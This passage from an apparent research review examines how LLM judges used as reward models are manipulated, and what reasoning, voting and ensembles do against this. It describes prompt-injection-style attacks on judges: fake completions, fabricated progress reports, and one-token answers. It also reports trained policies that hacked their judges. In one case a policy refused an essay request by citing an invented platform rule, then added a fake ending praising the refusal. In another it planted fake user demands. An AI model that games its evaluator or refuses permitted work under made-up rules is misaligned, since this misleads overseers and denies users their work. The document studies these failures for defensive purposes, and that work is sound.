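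The table compares two attacks. "Fake reasoning" adds text that imitates an argument for the attacker's answer. "Fake completion" makes it look as if the judge has already finished its task and then gives it a new instruction. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the good translation.

| Judge | Fake reasoning, Vanilla | Fake reasoning, Arena-Hard | Fake completion, Vanilla | Fake completion, Arena-Hard |
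|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 39.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.8% | 1.7% | 37.5% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The elaborate template almost eliminated failures under fake reasoning. A judge that has written its own translation can compare the answers with it, so a planted argument has less influence. But the same template made two of the judges far more vulnerable to fake completion, perhaps because a longer procedure gives the attacker more to imitate or more steps to make the judge skip. The templates differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this experiment which instruction was responsible.

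Small changes in wording can matter as much as the amount of reasoning. Li and colleagues adjusted the elaborate template piece by piece to resist fake completion. The new version still told the judge to write its own answer and explain its verdict, but Mistral-7B's failure rate under this attack fell from 96% to 14%. They had tuned the template on a different judge and one language pair, so the improvement at least partly carried over. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew the new template and adapted to it.

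Attack success also depended on the task. Across four judges comparing two answers, three attacks succeeded on average about 70% of the time on text summaries and 74% on code summaries, but only about 30% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. When an answer is either right or wrong, the judge can check it against something more definite than its own impression of quality.

### Answers that mislead without giving orders

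A policy can also mislead a judge by describing its work falsely, without writing any instructions to it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning of agents that had attempted tasks on websites, but left their actions and screenshots unchanged. Invented reports of progress raised the false-positive rates of two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though the screenshots contradicted the reports.

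Rewriting the reasoning in a more confident style without adding false information raised false-positive rates by only 5 to 10 points. This helps explain why bias tests and attack tests give different results. A judge can set aside an irrelevant label or a boastful tone once it notices, but a false claim about the work looks like evidence. The judge has to check the claim against the screenshots to reject it, so extra reasoning helps only if the judge makes that check.

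Ordinary explanations can have a similar effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. The judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw the answers alone, but only about 30% when each answer came with a plausible explanation. Explanations that used one of 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, were no more effective on average than plain ones. Explanations that mentioned nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer.

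Explanations made the judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The explanations lowered the judges' standard for accepting any answer, and Cai and colleagues found no clear change in how well the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who looked only at static accuracy would hardly notice the change, but the policy would receive more reward for wrong answers with plausible explanations.

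Weak judges also accept more wrong answers to text questions when they can read the reasoning behind them, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). In one example, a model had to identify the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It first placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned coherently from that mistake. A judge that only checks whether each step follows from the last will find little wrong with this answer. To catch the mistake, the judge has to know which album the song is on.

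This may be why larger judges often resist misleading content better. With plain explanations, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-VL judges rejected fell by 40 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 23 for the 8-billion one and 18 for the 32-billion one. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more likely to reject wrong answers. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one. Telling judges to solve the question before judging gave limited and inconsistent protection, so thinking first is not always enough when the judge can't work out the right answer.

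Developers can warn a judge not to trust what an answer says about itself. In *Gaming the Judge*, fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27 points without such a warning and by 18 points with one. But the measures that made judges harder to mislead also made them miss more real successes, which suggests that these measures mostly made the judges stricter. A stricter judge can still be better for training, since wrong rejections do less harm there than wrong acceptances.

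### How much thinking is useful?

Even on ordinary answers, longer reasoning helps only with some tasks. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes in Qwen3 judges that had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and worked without an answer key. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes reduced accuracy. In some of these failures, the judge's reasoning had led it to consider things irrelevant to the question.

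Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *SLMJury*. They tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 of which could give verdicts under both a 10-token and an 8,192-token limit. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the shorter limit. On general tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the longer limit. On the pronoun task, the longer limit raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

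The results probably differ because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer, while the judges in the Qwen3 study had to work out for themselves which solution was right. A judge that has the correct number needs to make only a quick comparison, and further reasoning gives it more chances to abandon the right verdict. The prompts also differed, because the one for short verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer. So whether reasoning helps in mathematics depends on what the judge has to check.

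Because thinking helps with some comparisons more than others, Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small model that decides which comparisons need a thinking judge. In their main tests, it matched the accuracy of always thinking with roughly half the compute. That could save a lot of compute in training, since thinking used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens on three datasets. But the router bases its choice partly on the answers. If the non-thinking judge is easier to fool, a policy could learn to write answers that the router sends to that judge. The researchers designed the router to cope with changes in the data, but they didn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

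Few studies vary the amount of thinking and also measure resistance to manipulation. Laddha and colleagues did both for five judges, using system prompts that told the judge to adopt one of six attitudes, such as strictness or leniency. They measured the gap between each judge's best and worst accuracy under these prompts. Increasing thinking from 10 to 8,192 tokens narrowed the gap for two judges and widened it for three. Phi-4-mini's gap grew from 1.1 to 11.7 points.

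That result may not make the reward much easier to exploit. Phi-4-mini's large drop came from the strict prompt, which made it reject correct answers when it reasoned at length. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the more dangerous problem, because the lenient prompt made it accept wrong answers. That prompt reduced its accuracy by 10.2 points under the short limit but by only 2.4 under the long one. A policy also can't normally edit the judge's system prompt, so these tests measure sensitivity to the developer's instructions better than resistance to manipulative answers.

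*Gaming the Judge* offers more direct evidence because the manipulation was in the text under evaluation. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different thinking budgets. A confident style raised its false-positive rate by 23 points with 1,000 thinking tokens and by 12 points with 4,000 to 8,000. Fabricated progress raised the rate by about 36 points with 1,000 tokens and 22 with 8,000. Even larger budgets brought small or inconsistent gains. Longer thinking therefore reduced the effect of both kinds of manipulation, but the proportional reduction was larger for style than for fabricated progress.

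## What does sampling many judgments and voting add?

A developer can sample several shorter chains of thought instead of one long one and combine their verdicts. The samples can run in parallel, so eight verdicts may take little longer than one, and a mistake in one chain doesn't carry over into the others. Voting usually makes a judge somewhat more accurate on benchmarks. Its effect on exploitable errors depends on how the developer combines the verdicts and whether the samples' errors are independent.

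### How DeepSeek-GRM judges and votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge designed for voting. The judge reads a prompt with one or more answers and first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that prompt. For a letter declining a wedding invitation, it might write that the refusal should be clear and the tone warm. It then critiques each answer by these principles and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

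A preliminary experiment showed that the quality of the principles matters. Gemma-2-27B judged 59.1% of hard chat comparisons correctly without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct scores. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The researchers therefore trained Gemma to write better principles, using a two-stage method called Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

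The first stage is rejective fine-tuning. An older DeepSeek model judged each set of labeled answers three times. The researchers discarded judgments that contradicted the label. They also discarded sets that the model judged correctly all three times, because those sets were too easy. They collected other judgments after showing the model the label, although this sometimes led it to take shortcuts in its critiques. The researchers then trained Gemma to imitate the remaining judgments.

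The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, and the judge is the policy being trained. It writes four judgments of the same answers. A judgment earns +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labeled best, and −1 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the principles or critiques are sound. The researchers used a fairly strong penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, because with weaker penalties the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of comparison.

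To vote, the judge scores the same answers k times, and the researchers shuffle the answers before each sample. If S(i, j) is the score of answer i in sample j, the final score is the sum

S*(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k).

Suppose a judge scores two letters four times, giving them 7 and 7, then 8 and 7, 6 and 7, and 8 and 6. The first letter wins by 29 to 27, although the first sample alone would have produced a tie and the third would have favored the second letter. With eight samples, totals range from 8 to 80, which makes ties rarer. The judge also writes new principles for each sample, so the total reflects a wider set of criteria.

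### Results on benchmarks

The table shows DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy in percent. The PPE benchmark has one part based on human preferences and another based on objectively correct answers. In the first row, the judge always generated the most likely next token. In the others, it sampled tokens with some randomness so that its verdicts could differ, which voting requires.

| Verdicts | Reward Bench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
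|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no randomness | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1, sampled | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8, sampled | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32, sampled | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

Going from 1 to 32 sampled verdicts raised the average by 3.1 points. But sampling had cost the judge 2 points in the first place, so 32 votes beat a single verdict without randomness by only 1.1 points. (A separate model that filters the samples raised the average further, to 72.8.)

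Voting helped least on PPE correctness, where the judge has to identify the right answer. With 32 votes it scored 60.4%, compared with 91.6% when it was shown a reference answer. Sampling more judgments won't produce the right answer if the judge can't recall or derive it.

Writing principles raised the average more than voting did. Removing principle-writing from the method lowered the average from 69.9 to 67.5 for a single verdict without randomness, and from 70.6 to 68.0 for eight votes. Moving from the single verdict to eight votes added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without them.

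Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared voting with using a bigger model. On Reward Bench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5, and one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter judge scored 88.4. The larger judge had received less fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, which biases the comparison toward voting. If the verdicts are equally long, voting also takes more computation, because 32 times 27 billion parameters is 864 billion, and the larger judge uses only some of its 671 billion for each token.

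The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 84.9 on a sample of 300 Reward Bench items, and the researchers concluded that long reasoning didn't help much with general judging. But R1 had no special training as a judge, and its results varied widely by task. It scored 95.6 on the reasoning portion, compared with 86.9 for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes, but did badly on hard chat and safety. This fits the evidence from Qwen3 judges that thinking helps most in mathematics and coding.

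All these figures measure static accuracy. The researchers show one example in which a scalar reward model was misled and DeepSeek-GRM was not, but they did not train a policy on DeepSeek-GRM's scores. They left its use in online reinforcement learning to future work and noted that generative judges are much slower than scalar models of the same size.

### Luck and bias in best-of-n sampling

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, which helps predict what voting does under optimization pressure. Bias is the error that recurs whenever the judge sees a certain kind of answer. Noise changes from one sample to the next, so repeated votes by the same judge cancel it but leave the bias.

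Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good answers, and the judge's verdicts vary randomly around the true quality with a standard deviation of one point. With one verdict per answer, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points through luck. If the judge averages 16 verdicts per answer, the standard deviation falls to a quarter of a point and the overrating to about 0.6. But if a phrase in one answer makes the judge overrate it by 2 points in every verdict, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

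In this example, averaging makes the exploit more likely to win. With single verdicts, the answer with the phrase comes first only about 32% of the time, because one of the 99 others often scores higher by chance. With 16 verdicts per answer, it wins almost every time. If some honest answer were better than the rest by more than 2 points, averaging would help that answer win instead, because it also makes real differences in quality easier to see.

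In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this for panels of judges. If a search picks the best of K answers, the expected overrating of the winner, apart from any offset common to all answers, is at most

√(2v ln K), where v = shared variance + individual variance / J.

Here J is the number of judges, and v is the variance of their average error. Adding judges shrinks only the part of v that comes from errors the judges don't share. If a quarter of one judge's error variance is shared with the others, even an unlimited number of judges can only halve the bound. The bound grows slowly with the number of answers searched, rising by about 41% from 100 answers to 10,000.

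They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were 2 points better. Disagreement between judges can reveal individual errors, but detecting shared ones takes outside evidence, such as an answer key or human ratings.

In an experiment on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers per problem from a very small policy. Compared with using one judge, averaging all five overrated the chosen answers less and raised the share of problems with a correct choice by 2.8 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8). The panel still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. No more complex weighting of the judges clearly beat a plain average at choosing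 correct answers.

### Averaging during training

Random errors in the judge's scores matter less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling, because answers that score too high by chance at some training steps are roughly offset by similar answers that score too low at others. If the judge adds an average of 2 points for a certain phrase, the expected bonus is the same whether it gives one verdict or averages 16. Averaging therefore mostly makes the updates less noisy, which helps the policy learn both real improvements and exploits.

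A developer can also reduce this noise by judging more answers. Suppose the answers' true quality and the judge's noise both have a standard deviation of one point, and there is enough compute for 64 verdicts. Judging 64 answers once each gives an average reward with a variance of 2/64, or about 0.03. Judging 16 answers four times each gives 1.25/16, or about 0.08. So repeated verdicts are worthwhile mainly when generating another answer takes much more compute than judging one again. A thinking judge often generates more text than the policy does, so judging more answers is usually the better choice.

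GRPO complicates this because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which includes the judge's noise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formulas for GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group's average. Suppose one of four equally good answers contains a trick worth half a point, and each verdict has noise of one point. Under Dr. GRPO, the trick's expected advantage is 0.375 however many verdicts the judge averages. Under GRPO, it is about 0.4 with one verdict and 1.2 with 16, because averaging reduces the noise in the standard deviation. The advantage of a real improvement worth half a point would increase by the same amount.

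*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) at Apple, describes the ideal policy that such training reaches if it runs to completion. With a penalty of strength λ on KL divergence, this policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. If λ is 0.5, a 2-point bias makes an answer about 55 times more likely relative to an equally good answer without the bias.

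A policy trained on the average of n independently drawn reward models provably approaches the policy for the mean reward, and the expected gap in true quality between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The mean-reward policy is the best one possible under the penalty used in training if the models' errors average out to zero. But if the models share a bias, the mean-reward policy exploits it, and a larger ensemble brings the trained policy closer to that one.

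### Majority votes and vetoes

A majority vote turns many verdicts into a single yes or no, so, unlike averaging, it changes the expected reward. The table shows how often an answer passes when the judge gives nine independent verdicts. The last column uses a stricter rule, under which a single rejection fails the answer.

| Accepted by one verdict | Accepted by a majority of nine | Accepted by all nine |
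|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 98% | 13% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote makes a trick work less often if it fools the judge in fewer than half of single verdicts, and more often if it fools the judge in more than half. This can matter a lot on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem one time in fifty and a trick fools the judge in one verdict in five, a vote of nine cuts the trick's success rate to 2%, so it no longer has an advantage over solving the problem. But a trick that fools the judge in 70% of single verdicts succeeds even more often under the vote. Comparisons between two answers work the same way. If a single verdict favors the answer with the trick 60% of the time, a majority of nine favors it 73% of the time.

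*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) drew verdicts at random from eight judges on answers to mathematics problems. Going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Voting must have rejected some wrong answers more reliably, but the increase in its acceptance of others was slightly larger.

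*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tested models on checking the steps of mathematical solutions, reports much larger losses. On two measures with perturbed material, majority voting cut gpt-oss-20b's score from 76% to 32% and from 54% to 31%. If these are plain accuracies, voting alone can't explain the first drop. When a model's individual answers are right 76% of the time, its majority answer must be right on at least about half of the items, so something else probably changed between the runs. Voting was more useful after fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B reached 82% at locating errors with voting. The researchers conclude that voting helps a model that has learned the right rule but sometimes misapplies it, and reinforces the mistakes of a model that has learned the wrong rule.

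Voting is also unreliable against answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested answers such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" on judges that had a reference answer. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning and a majority vote over five judgments lowered the average false-positive rate of a large Qwen model but raised that of a small one. The experiment added both at once, so it doesn't show how much voting contributed.

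Majority voting works poorly on some tasks because errors are hard to find. Suppose a proof contains a mistake that one check in five catches. A majority of nine checks will reject the proof only 2% of the time, whereas a rule that rejects it after a single objection will do so 87% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), majority voting barely helped models check competition proofs, while a single-objection rule helped, and the gains kept growing with more checks. The researchers report that models rarely objected to correct proofs, since they usually gave sound reasons before pointing to an error. On tasks where false objections are common, the single-objection rule would reject many good answers.

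Letting a small minority of judges veto an output can help when a panel accepts too many invalid ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 models to decide whether outputs were valid. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. A minority veto raised this to 30.9%, still less than a third, while the panel accepted 95.5% of the valid outputs.

Strict rules are attractive for training, where wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections. But they also change which tricks work best. If a judge accepts a correct answer 95% of the time on a single check, that answer passes nine checks in a row 63% of the time. A trick that the judge accepts 98% of the time passes all nine 83% of the time, so its advantage over the correct answer grows from 3 percentage points to about 20. The judge accepts the bare assurance from the invented example every time, so it passes under any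 rule.

### Ensembles and panels of different judges

Repeated verdicts from one judge share that judge's biases. Using several different models can remove more bias, because some biases are specific to one model. Researchers first studied this with scalar reward models, which give the same answer the same score every time, so a policy can learn to exploit all of a model's errors, including accidental ones. An ensemble reduces the effect of errors that only one member makes.

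*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways to combine scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree. Almost every ensemble did better than a single model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the researchers saw no overoptimization with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Averaging led to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

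Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With the PPO algorithm, the two cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it completely also required a small KL divergence penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later found that one reward model with three output layers protected a policy about as well as three separate models, with much less compute.

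*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the other, the members differed only in their later fine-tuning. Separate pretraining worked better, presumably because the members' errors were more varied. Both kinds beat single reward models, but policies still learned exploits that raised every member's score. Taking the lowest score doesn't help against such an exploit, because no member gives it a low score.

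Current language models also share many errors when they act as judges. The estimate that nine judges are worth about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), who tested nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged how pairs of short texts were related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

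k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset, φ was 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes for nine judges. However many judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. A developer who knows which judge is best may therefore do better using that judge alone. People also often disagree about these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

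Choosing more accurate judges doesn't make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 in its main panel of ten judges, but 0.56 among highly accurate frontier models, even though they came from different companies. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth fewer than two independent judges. Of the panels tested, those that mixed frontier and open-weight models had the most independent errors and the most accurate majority votes.

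These correlations come from fixed sets of ordinary items. Training could make the problem worse, because an answer that fools the whole panel gets a higher reward than one that fools a single member. A policy would therefore tend to produce answers that exploit the judges' shared errors, even if those errors are rare at first.

### Policies trained on pooled verdicts

Since 2025, several groups have trained policies on pooled verdicts, usually with good results. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a policy for creative and other writing using a judge that compares answers in pairs. Using two votes per comparison instead of one improved the policy further. *RRC* (2026) tested a wider range of vote counts, using judges with about 3 billion parameters. Policies kept improving as the number of votes increased, whether they wrote 8 or 16 answers per prompt, but each additional vote helped less than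 the last.

Other methods combine the verdicts from comparing an answer with several others. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has a thinking judge compare every pair of answers and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The researchers trained a language model on these ratings. The method can also take a majority vote within each comparison, but a full tournament of eight answers takes 28 comparisons even with one vote per comparison.

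*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by matching each new answer with only three earlier ones. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each answer's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. Like averaging, this reduces the effect of a single odd verdict. But if the judge consistently prefers answers that use a certain trick, those answers will beat most of their opponents and get high ratings.

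Voting may improve the final policy only by giving a clearer signal, so a better policy doesn't show that voting removed exploits. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how finer scores can help even when they are no more accurate. Its judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the number of tied answers in all eight settings. Ties matter under GRPO because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward.

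With gpt-oss-20b as the training judge, ratings agreed less often with the reference labels in all four settings, but training on them produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Voting also produces finer-grained scores, so some of its benefit in training may come from breaking ties. The final grader, gpt-oss-120b, comes from the same family as the training judge, so the policies may also have gained by exploiting errors the two models share.

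Voting gives much weaker protection when the policy itself supplies the votes. Some training methods have no judge and reward an answer if it matches the majority of the policy's own answers to the same question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science problems this way. By step 846, the model was reasoning to the correct result on two unrelated problems and then giving "0" as its final answer to both. All of its answers agreed, so it received the full reward.

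## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge that reasons?

A judge's results on bias tests and planted attacks may not carry over to training. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared policies trained against answer-only judges with policies trained against thinking judges. Policies exploited every answer-only judge. With the better thinking judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising along with the training judge's, but when the researchers read one high-scoring policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked.

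### How the experiment worked

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, used its highest reasoning effort to score answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 labeled examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores.

The answer-only judges learned to output the gold judge's mark directly. The thinking judges trained in two stages. First they imitated the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its marks, a process called distillation. Then they practiced with GRPO, where each judgment earned a reward of

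1 − (judge's mark − gold mark)² / 81,

or −1 if it contained no valid mark. A judge that gave 5 where the gold judge gave 8 would earn about 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. After distillation alone, 5 to 10% of judgments had faults such as endless repetition, and GRPO reduced this to under 1%. Thinking judges take more compute to train and run, so the largest had 8 billion parameters.

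The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all of which could already follow instructions. They trained on requests that the judges had not seen. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 further requests.

The judges' prompt already included a defense, because policies in preliminary runs had learned to write answers aimed at the judge. The prompt marked where the answer began and ended, and instructed the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

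Because the gold judge defines quality in this design, a training judge that copied all of its mistakes would count as perfect.

### Answer-only judges of every size failed

Most policies came to earn the maximum mark of 9 from their answer-only judges. By the end of training, all of them showed severe reward hacking, with high marks from the training judge and low marks from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and gold marks peaked higher before it set in, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. The researchers also tried penalizing KL divergence from the starting model, using the Llama policy and the largest judge, but the policy hacked the judge at all four penalty strengths they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

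Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of judge size on school mathematics problems that have an answer key. The table shows the results of training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against answer-only Qwen2.5 judges that could not see the key.

| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at the start | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
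|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The wrong answers that the judges rewarded were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. A larger policy wrote one for the 7-billion-parameter judge in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy failed to learn from the largest judge, but it didn't clearly improve in a control run that used the answer key as the reward either, so the judge may not be the cause. The two smaller judges did make the policy worse, which the answer key did not. Wang's runs were much shorter than those of Liu and colleagues, and the largest judge might have done worse with more training.

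### Rising scores for useless answers

Policies also earned nearly perfect marks from the thinking judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but this time the gold judge's marks rose too. Those marks rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues took the speedup as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy after long exploration.

They inspected about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge and found the same strategy throughout. For instance, when a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits worth changing, the policy refused and claimed that the platform didn't allow it to write essays. It then added a line that looked like the end of the answer, followed by a note that the refusal was correct and well explained. Finally, it invented a rule that banned exactly what the user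 had requested and stated several times that the request had broken it.

In its reasoning about this answer, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real. It concluded that refusing was correct, found nothing adversarial in the answer, and gave it a 9. Longer reasoning would help only if it led the judge to check where the rule came from. The fake ending makes that less likely because the text after it no longer looks like part of the policy's answer.

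The researchers changed the format, content and structure of the gold judge's prompt and wrote instructions aimed at this trick. They also added rules to the system prompt, which models are supposed to give more weight to than the text they are judging. The judge still failed to detect the trick, even though OpenAI had trained it to resist prompt injection.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. In the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A related 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained with these judges scored 36.4%.

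On the benchmark's other part, hard questions about subjects such as software and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1%. The baseline there was the stronger o3-mini, which explains some of the difference. GPT-4.1 was also instructed to write its own answer to the hard questions before comparing the other two, which it wasn't for creative writing. Having its own answer may have made a refusal look worse.

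The two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. Their gold scores had also risen, so a policy's gold score can rise without the policy learning a trick that fools other judges.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues ran the gold judge at three levels of effort and trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate its reasoning at each level. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge's high-effort marks and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

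| Effort | Average reasoning | Agreement | Outcome of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Training marks rose fast, with more severe hacking than at medium effort |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better gold marks, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, but lower on average than at high effort |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Gold marks kept rising |

This is some of the most direct evidence that judge compute affects how a policy exploits its reward, because the judges were all the same size. But their training also differed. The low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others, because the researchers dropped examples where the gold judge's low-effort mark differed from its high-effort mark. The high-effort judge also learned to imitate the same kind of reasoning that the gold judge used to grade the policies. It may have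 done better because it reasoned for longer or because it reasoned more like the gold judge.

### What the other comparisons show

Several further experiments each changed one part of the design. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers before policy training, and what happened when policies trained on that judge's scores.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold marks during policy training |
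|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, thinking, no distillation | 85.1 | Showed hacking |
| 8B, thinking, no distillation | 86.0 | Showed hacking |
| 4B, thinking, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, thinking, with distillation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement predicted training outcomes poorly. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed in training, while the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge, which had one of the lowest, produced policies whose gold scores kept rising.

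The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold judge had written for each request. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9, and a trained judge's by about 2 points. But policies still hacked the trained judge, so giving an answer-only judge the rubrics was not a substitute for thinking.

Reasoning alone did not stop policies from exploiting a judge. Judges trained only with GRPO, without distillation, also wrote out their reasoning, yet policies exploited them much as they exploited answer-only judges. An ordinary Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, with no training on the gold judge's scores, was also a poor source of rewards. The scores it gave the policies soon rose, but the gold judge's scores improved little.

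The smallest thinking judge had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained with distillation. Policies trained on its scores peaked higher and then declined less than those trained with an answer-only judge of the same size. They still declined, so a judge seems to need a certain amount of ability before thinking has its full effect.

Finally, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose between two answers. The reward for each of a policy's answers was its average win rate against the other answers to the same request. On held-out pairs, the answer-only judge agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and the thinking judge did so 94.8% of the time. The policy trained against the answer-only judge again learned to hack it, while the gold scores of the policy trained against the thinking judge again rose.

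The Llama policy trained on the thinking judge's comparisons did even better on Arena-Hard-V2 than the one that learned to refuse. With an adjustment for style, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard questions, second only to o3 on both. Without the adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2% and beat o3.

The policy also used a different strategy. In one case, a user wanted a script to take screenshots from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then restated the user's request with extra demands about headings and the exact last word of the answer. Its own answer met these demands. It also added dozens of fake endings and repeatedly claimed that the answer was correct. GPT-4.1 mistook the extra demands for the user's and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

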